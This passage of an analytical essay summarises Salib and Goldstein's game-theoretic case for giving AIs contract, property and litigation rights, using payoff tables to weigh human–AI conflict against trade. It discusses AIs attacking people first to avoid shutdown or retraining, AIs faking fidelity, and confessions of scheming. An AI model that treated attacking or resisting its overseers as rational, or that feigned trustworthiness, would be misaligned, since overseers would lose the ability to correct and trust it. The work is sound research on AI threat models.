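Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how the law could make peace worthwhile for people and for AIs that don't share people's goals. They consider AIs of roughly human ability that can plan and could do serious harm but couldn't be sure of winning a conflict. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to disable it before it does. Salib and Goldstein treat each side as a single player.

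| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI's payoff is listed first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in terms of the players' own goals. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this depends on assumptions, including that attacking is better than having to defend, and say that other models of the same conflict would make it an assurance game from the start.

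Threatening an AI with punishment would not help, they argue, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted looks more promising. Suppose people still use the AI for their own ends but must treat it less badly. An obedient AI then gets 1,500 instead of 0, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. With these payoffs, the AI prefers obeying to attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and people prefer using it to leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000).

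This peace is fragile. If the payoff for attacking alone were 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right could end the dilemma. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than 3,000. The right is also hard to trust, because every improvement for the AI comes at people's expense and gives them a reason to withdraw the right.

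Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Their example is a sale in which each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, that side gets 0 and the other gets 5. With a court to enforce the contract, a party that breaks it alone gets 2 instead of 5, and its victim gets 2 instead of 0. For the party in breach, this has the same effect as a fidelity term that subtracts 3 from its payoff. The victim is better off with the court, because a fidelity term does not compensate a person whose trust was misplaced.

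A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. Each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

The result depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains better. Attacking also remains better if trade is likely to end soon because one side expects to have no further use for the other.

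Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she could earn $500 in that time, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its machines even if it could do the work better. If it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it might prefer to take that energy from them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI powerful enough to attack with almost no loss to itself would have no reason to trade.

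Even if trade is worth more than an attack, the two sides are in an assurance game, and each has to expect the other to cooperate. If trade is worth *R* in total, cooperating is better when the chance that the other side cooperates is above 1,000/(*R* − 4,000). At 1,667 trades, each side would have to be 99.9 per cent sure. At 2,000 trades, when *R* is 6,000, it would have to be more than 50 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself show people's peaceful intentions and that small trades would build trust. The trades would show that the other side finds trade worthwhile now, but as with the AI that kept a hundred promises, they wouldn't show what it would do when it no longer needed a partner.

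### Changing values or changing the law

Enforceable contracts and a fidelity term both lower the payoff for breaking a promise, but in different ways.

| | Fidelity term | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Deters a breach that nobody will discover | yes | no |
| What the truster must know | the AI's values | that a court will enforce the contract |
| Compensates the truster after a breach | no | yes |
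| Deters an AI whose training failed | no | yes, if it has something to lose |
| Protects an AI from people who cheat it | no | yes |
| Deters an attack that would destroy the courts | up to the size of the term | no |

For ordinary trade, the legal remedy is easier to rely on. It is much easier to check whether courts enforce contracts than to check what an AI values, and the remedy works even if the AI's developers made mistakes. It also gives the AI some reason to trust people, which no change to its own values can do. But it needs new laws, which people could later repeal. Stastny and colleagues' foundation would avoid part of this difficulty, because its human trustees could make contracts for the AI under existing law. Stastny and colleagues admit that binding the trustees to represent an AI's interests might be hard.

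A fidelity term can deter breaches that courts cannot detect or punish, including the most dangerous ones, in which an AI expects to escape the law altogether. But in those cases the AI also has the most to gain by imitating fidelity, and the truster has no earlier examples to learn from. A company that relied on the term alone would therefore be least able to check its estimate of the AI's fidelity when a breach would be most dangerous.

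The legal and psychological remedies also conflict over privacy. People can't confirm a fidelity term without examining the AI, and Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights, partly because an AI could use privacy to develop dangerous capabilities. But an AI deciding whether to confess to scheming needs to think about the offer without giving itself away, so the commenter on the Alignment Forum suggests letting it do so in a demonstrably private place. An independent inspector could meet both needs by reporting only whether the AI would keep a particular promise, if both the AI and the people relying on it trusted the inspector.
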